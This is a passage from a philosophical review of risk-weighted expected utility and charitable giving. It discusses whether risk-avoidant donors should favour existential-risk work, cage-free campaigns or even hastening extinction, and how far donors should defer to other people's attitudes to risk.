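Under REU alone, a moderately risk-avoidant donor still does best by funding work to reduce existential risk. But risk-avoidance strengthens the case for cage-free campaigns, because hens are probably already suffering on a huge scale and REU gives extra weight to bad states of the world. If the effects on existential risk last only 100 to 1,000 years, the campaigns are the better choice. Strong ambiguity aversion counts against the existential-risk project far more than risk-avoidance does, because nobody can be confident that the project would lower the danger rather than raise it.

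Duffy describes many of her inputs as guesses, and she leaves out indirect effects. More importantly for Pettigrew's argument, her model does not include a long, miserable future, though she suggests that later versions might include risks of future suffering. In the current version, preventing a catastrophe saves something valuable and never makes a terrible future more likely. The favourable REU scores for existential risk therefore depend on the assumption that Pettigrew disputes.

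### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, accept for the sake of argument that a donor should be very risk-avoidant, but deny that she should hasten extinction. If she is worried about a long miserable future, she could work on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or long-lasting moral atrocities like factory farming and war. For any given reduction in the probability of misery, it is better to make the middling and happy futures more likely than to make extinction more likely. This is true whatever her attitude to risk, because the first option stochastically dominates the second.

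In Pettigrew's model, hastening extinction lowers the probability of the miserable future by about one in a trillion. With r(p) = p^1.5, this is worth 8.9 million units after subtracting the value of the lost chances of better futures. Moving the same amount of probability from the miserable future to the middling one would be worth about 15 million. A programme that worked directly on the causes of misery would therefore do as much good if it reduced the probability of the miserable future by only about 60% as much.

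Kowalczyk and Venkatesh expect such work to be more feasible and to help people alive today as well. They acknowledge a possible objection that threats of this kind are hard to eliminate, because they could return at any point over a very long future. But they doubt that anyone could make extinction more likely without making a long miserable future more likely too. Pettigrew's imaginary charity offers a peaceful and painless end, which they don't think is a real option. On the numbers above, an attempt to raise the probability of extinction would lose its whole advantage if it raised the probability of the miserable future by even 0.6 in a trillion.

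They claim only that donors don't face a simple choice between earlier and later extinction, not that later extinction is always better. This seems a convincing answer to the idea that a risk-avoidant donor should hasten extinction, but it is a much weaker defence of spending on prevention. If Pettigrew's probabilities are right, preventing extinction still lowers the risk-weighted value of the world, and the donor would do better to reduce the causes of misery. Longtermists might welcome this alternative, since they also aim to improve the long-run future, but many would have to give up the priority they place on survival.

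### A puzzle about two planets

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also use a deliberately unrealistic example to raise a problem for REU itself. REU can imply that a person who thinks civilisation is too risky should prefer that humanity not survive even for a while. One might expect such a person to want humanity to survive that long, in case it becomes able to prevent the same risk elsewhere.

Suppose there are two planets, ours and a nearby one. There is a 30% chance that civilisations everywhere become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², a planet with a civilisation is worth −100 + (0.49 × 200) = −2, so a risk-avoidant decision-maker would prefer an empty planet.

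Humanity can end now, or wait to see whether it develops a technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending here. The technology has an even chance of working. If humanity ends now, our planet is worth 0 and the other remains a gamble between dystopia and utopia. If humanity waits, there is a 15% chance that the other planet is out of reach and a dystopia, a 50% chance that both planets end up empty, and a 35% chance that the other is out of reach and a utopia. The two options are worth:

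- End now: −2, the value of the gamble on the other planet
- Wait: −100 + (0.7225 × 100) + (0.1225 × 100) = −15.5

Waiting is much worse, even though it only adds a chance of replacing a gamble worth −2 with a certain 0. This is because REU weights an outcome partly by its rank. Waiting halves the probabilities of both dystopia and utopia, and adds an empty planet as an outcome ranked between them. The weight on utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, while the weight on dystopia falls by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. Someone who cared only about avoiding great suffering would wait, because waiting reduces the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30% to 15%.

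Philosophers already knew that REU can lead people to turn down free information. Buchak defends this by arguing that information is sometimes misleading, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that waiting for a new ability doesn't carry that danger. They leave open whether the example is a strong reason to reject REU.

Buchak's answer to the problem of choices made in sequence is a partial reply. A decision-maker who could resolve now never to use the technology would value waiting at −2, the same as ending now. She would have to keep to this plan even if the technology worked, when using it would be worth 0 and not using it −2. This avoids the loss, but it also means she places no value in advance on being able to remove a risk she considers unacceptable.

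## Whose attitude to risk a donor should use

Buchak's results depend on a donor's risk function and her α, but Buchak leaves open where either should come from. A donor might use her own attitudes, those of the people she is trying to help, or an objective standard for anyone who acts on others' behalf. She also has to decide whether to treat giving as an individual or a collective act. If it is individual, the status quo includes everyone else's donations. If it is collective, the status quo is what would happen without any of the donors' gifts, and using the donors' own attitudes means combining attitudes that may conflict.

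Buchak expects many of these approaches to lead to risk-avoidance, ambiguity aversion or both. Many people have these attitudes, and there may be a good case that an objective standard would require them. But she notes that many people also give extra weight to very small chances of something good, which would favour existential lottery tickets.

### What donors' attitudes predict

In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) tested whether people's attitudes to risk and ambiguity predict which charities they support. They recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the UK and analysed the 1,245 who failed no more than one attention or comprehension check. Participants earned 75 pence by filling in questionnaires and could give some or all of it to either a "sure-thing" charity or a "probabilistic" one. The sure-thing charity treated parasitic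 worms, handed out cash or distributed bed nets, while the probabilistic charity worked to prevent pandemics, nuclear war or disasters caused by artificial intelligence.

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers showed each participant 25 boxes, one of which held a bomb. Each box a participant opened paid 2 pence, but opening the one with the bomb wiped out the winnings. About 84% opened fewer than 13 boxes, which the researchers counted as risk-averse. That cut-off is slightly too high, since opening 12 boxes pays as much on average as opening 13. In a separate task with Ellsberg-style urns, 34% were ambiguity-averse, 47% neutral and 19% ambiguity-seeking.

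Only 36% of participants gave anything, and 85% of those chose the sure-thing charity. Neither attitude predicted their choice. Among the 307 donors in the main analysis, each extra box opened changed the estimated chance of choosing the probabilistic charity by 0.000, with a standard error of 0.005. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes conclude that any effect is negligible, which seems too strong. A donor who opened five boxes and one who opened fifteen could still differ by about ten percentage points in their chance of choosing the probabilistic charity, which is a lot when only 15% of donors chose one. In a later round, each participant saw a single charity. About 36% gave to a sure-thing charity and 23% to a probabilistic one, and again neither attitude helped to explain the difference.

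The researchers had predicted that risk-averse people would favour sure things. Buchak's model implies this for donors with difference-making risk aversion, but not for donors who care about how the world goes, because all three probabilistic charities offer something like existential insurance. A mixture of the two kinds of donor could therefore hide an effect. Donors who chose probabilistic charities also tended to rate them as having more impact (a correlation of 0.42), although they gave these ratings after choosing. Disagreement about what works may therefore explain more of their choices than attitudes to risk do.

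### The case for neutrality

Snowden thinks a donor should set her own attitude to risk aside. He argues that choices about other people's welfare differ from choices about one's own, so a donor should maximise expected welfare even if she may be risk-averse in her own affairs. In an earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences* (2015), he makes one practical allowance: a donor might reasonably play safe in the short term if disappointment could stop her giving later.

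One argument for neutrality is that REU can treat individuals unfairly. Suppose one programme would save a village if the harvest elsewhere is good, and another would save a village of the same size if that harvest is bad. Both outcomes are equally likely. A risk-avoidant donor who looks at total welfare prefers the second programme, although the people in both villages need help equally and are equally likely to get it. She can reply that she is trying to protect the world against its worst outcomes, but the villagers who lose out might reasonably ask why their lives should count for less.

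In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao argues for risk neutrality by considering the many decisions a person makes over time. He claims that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. If our preference about the whole series of choices should guide each choice within it, we should maximise expected value each time.

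For example, a donor with r(p) = p² might choose between producing 1 unit of good for certain and taking an even chance of 3 units or nothing. She values the gamble at 0.75, so she takes the certain unit. If she faces the choice three times and the results are independent, she values taking all three gambles at 3.09, slightly more than the 3 units she could have for certain. Over a hundred such choices, she values the gambles at more than 140, compared with 100 for the safe options.

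This is a good reason for someone who funds many small, unrelated projects to worry less about risk. It is a weaker reason when the gifts all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, because their results don't average out in this way.

### Buchak's case for caution

Buchak defends almost the opposite view in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) and *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). Under her Risk Principle, when we decide for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume that the person has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

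Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the example Buchak uses to support this. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you can apply heat or ice:

| Treatment | If it is a spasm | If it is a pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Complete relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

Buchak thinks that if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, you should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Knowing that most people would choose heat wouldn't be enough to justify applying it. She contrasts this with buying someone ice cream, where knowing that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate. She argues that the cases differ because there is no default flavour, whereas caution is the default when we take risks for others, since we should take only risks that nobody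 could reasonably reject.

Buchak gives a rough limit to how cautious one can reasonably be. She thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that the ratio should not be much higher. At that ratio, r(0.5) = 1/6, so an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth about 17 units. For risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, k is then about 2.6. That is well above the 1.4 at which preventing extinction starts to look harmful in Pettigrew's four-future model, but below the 3 or so required for that result with more hopeful probabilities.

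Buchak extends the principle to future people. Since we don't know their attitudes to risk, she concludes that any decision whose largest effects fall on a large group of them should be very risk-avoidant. She applies this to climate policy, where it leads to recommendations much like those of the precautionary principle.

In the abstract for a July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. She offers a general scheme for principles about taking such risks, whether or not the other person's attitude to risk is known, and several ways to fill it in. She has a preferred version but doesn't specify it in the abstract. Her 2017 paper already connected the two problems. If justice is whatever people would choose without knowing which position in society they will occupy, each position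 is like one outcome of a gamble, so giving extra weight to the worse outcomes means giving extra weight to the people who are worse off.

### Pettigrew's climbers

Pettigrew agrees that we should usually be cautious on other people's behalf, but thinks Buchak goes too far. Under her principle, a one-in-a-million chance that someone would reject a risk is enough to rule it out, even if all the evidence suggests they would welcome it. He prefers to give cautious attitudes extra weight without letting them always decide the matter.

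Pettigrew's example is a group of eight climbers roped together on a snowy mountain. The next stretch is dangerous, and if the leader falls, she will pull the others down with her. She must decide whether to continue before she can consult the others. They all agree on the odds and on how much they value the summit and dread an injury, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He limits the extra weight to decisions that might harm someone, so it wouldn't apply to choosing between a holiday that will be very good and one that might be good or wonderful.

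Pettigrew suggests combining different attitudes by averaging everyone's risk functions, with more weight for more risk-avoidant people. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue. The combined attitude might therefore be cautious enough to favour hastening extinction, even if the donor is risk-neutral or risk-inclined.

But this kind of average makes his conclusion hard to reach. The REU of a gift under an averaged risk function is the average of its REUs under the individual functions. In the four-future model, a gift to prevent extinction is worth −8.9 million units to someone with r(p) = p^1.5, but about a billion to someone who is risk-neutral. If everyone else has r(p) = p^1.5, the average becomes positive once risk-neutral people hold about 0.9% of the total weight. Someone with r(p) = √p values the gift at about 160 billion units, so such people would need far less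 weight to make the average positive.

In the box experiment, about 9% of participants were risk-neutral and 7% were risk-seeking. The task doesn't measure their risk functions directly, but the results suggest that such people aren't extremely rare. Pettigrew would have to give them almost no weight or combine attitudes in another way. He offers the average only as an illustration, so this doesn't refute his principle, but his argument needs a method of combining attitudes that he hasn't supplied.

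Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the climbing example supports giving extra weight to caution at all. They suggest a more natural explanation is that the leader has a duty to avoid a serious risk of harming people who haven't consented to it. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better, without insisting that it exists.

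If they are right, the example of the climbers has little bearing on most charitable gifts. When a food programme fails, the people it was meant to help are usually no worse off than they would have been without it. Consent matters more when a project could leave people worse off.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why a donor should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If a risk function is a judgement about strategy, as Buchak holds, it isn't obvious that a donor who wants to promote someone's interests must adopt his risk function, unless she is his legal proxy or elected representative. And if she should take everyone's attitude into account, she could give equal weight to complaints about too much caution and too little. Buchak concedes that favouring one kind of complaint looks unprincipled, but defends it with cases like the injured muscle.

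### When a choice changes who will exist

Deferring to future people is harder still, because what we do now affects who they will be and how they will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would be equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up risk-averse. If she waited until her stable thirties, she would have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory but not very happy life and would grow up risk-seeking.

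Suppose the three lives are worth 100, −100 and 10. With the cautious child's risk function, say r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −50, so the parent should wait. With the bold child's, say r(p) = √p, it is worth about 41, so she should go ahead. Either choice therefore turns out to be wrong. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited, and if she waits, the bold child's attitude implies that she should have gone ahead.

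She could instead judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but this causes a problem in another example. A couple can live in a suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, or in a city, where they would have a bold child. In both places the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but either life would be slightly better in the suburb. The city can still score higher, because a bold attitude makes the same kind of gamble look better. The couple would then have to choose the city, even though their child's life would be worse there whether it was happy or unhappy.

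Buchak's default avoids these puzzles when we know nothing about future people's attitudes to risk, by fixing one risk function in advance. The puzzles return if we can predict how a policy will shape those attitudes, because under her principle we should then use what we know. Pettigrew's partial answer is that we should avoid a risk if we would avoid it on behalf of each possible population considered separately. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the same puzzles can arise with populations that are all cautious but to different degrees.

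### Respecting a group or each person in it

Even if everyone has the same attitude to risk and is certain to exist, a donor can take that attitude into account in two ways. A group method applies the shared risk function to the sum of everyone's welfare. A person-by-person method adds up the risk-weighted values of each person's own prospects. Mogensen shows that the two methods can give different results.

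Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p². They can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or let a coin flip decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing.

| Method | 5 units each | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 10 | 11 |
| Person by person | 10 | 5.5 |

The group method favours the coin flip because the total will be 11 however the coin lands. But each person values an even chance of 11 at only 2.75, so both would rather have the certain 5.

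Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires the person-by-person method. Buchak's principle rests on the idea that we shouldn't expose people to risks they might not take for themselves, and that we should be able to justify our choice to each of them. Someone who flips the coin against both people's wishes can't claim to have met either requirement. In the published version, Mogensen (2024) compares such a choice to paternalism, because it replaces a person's judgement about her own welfare with someone else's.

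The person-by-person method is a problem for anyone who cares only about producing good outcomes. If the value of an outcome is its total welfare, the method picks the option that is certain to be worse. Someone who also cares about equality could reject this example, since the coin flip leaves one person with nothing. But Mogensen gives a second example, based on the Allais choices. Both people prefer the same lottery, although on every ticket the two lotteries produce the same pair of winnings and differ at most in who receives which. An impartial person who cares only about outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer either lottery, whatever she thinks about equality.

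The method also fails when it is uncertain who will exist, because valuing a person's prospects requires knowing how well off she would be in every possible outcome. Mogensen argues that if she doesn't exist in one of them, she has no level of welfare there, not even zero. Some philosophers assign zero, which would let the method work, but he finds this no more credible than assigning a temperature to logic. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for attitudes to risk would have little relevance to the long-run future.

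One could also work out each person's prospects assuming that a particular population exists, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with an example that shows a problem with this method. There are three equally likely states, and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p². Options G and H differ only in what happens to Csaba in the third state.

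| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under G | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist |
| Csaba under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under G, each state contains a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. G is worth 4 + (4/9 × 6) = 6.67. Under H, the second and third states contain the same three people, so the method groups those states together. Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba's even chance of 1 is worth 0.25. The group is therefore worth 5.25, and H is worth 4 + (4/9 × 1.25) = 4.56. Adding a person whose life is worth living, while changing nothing for anyone else, makes the option's value much lower under this method.

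The group method doesn't have this problem, because total welfare is defined in every outcome. Pettigrew uses it and had already considered the objection that it can override what everyone affected wants. He answered that any plausible decision theory requires choosing an option that is certain to produce more total welfare. Even expected utility maximisers can override a unanimous preference if the people affected disagree about the probabilities.

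But Mogensen argues that a principle with this result can't be justified by respect for people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew responded in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we owe the people affected a justification for our risk function, but not necessarily for the final choice. His reason is that utilitarianism requires us to value total welfare but leaves open which risk function to use, just as it leaves open which of several reasonable probability estimates to use. If the people affected complain that they all preferred another option, we can answer that they were thinking about their own welfare and we were thinking about everyone's.

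Mogensen gives two replies. First, if only producing good outcomes matters morally, and several risk functions are equally suitable for producing them, there is no moral reason to favour the one that the people affected happen to have. A duty to use theirs must come from a separate ideal of respect. Second, any convincing ideal of that kind should also forbid us to override what they all want. Telling Afryea and Beom-seok that we used their own risk function would be a poor defence of the coin flip, since 11 is better than 10 on every risk function.

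The reply to Pettigrew's distinction seems right, and it weakens his case that donors who aren't risk-avoidant should choose as if they were. He addresses that argument to utilitarians, who have no obvious reason to accept the duty it requires. His argument about donors who are already risk-avoidant is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on deferring to anyone. Buchak's donor, who wants only to do the most good, is in a similar position to the utilitarians. She may still be risk-avoidant, but she needs a reason other than respect for the people she is trying to help.
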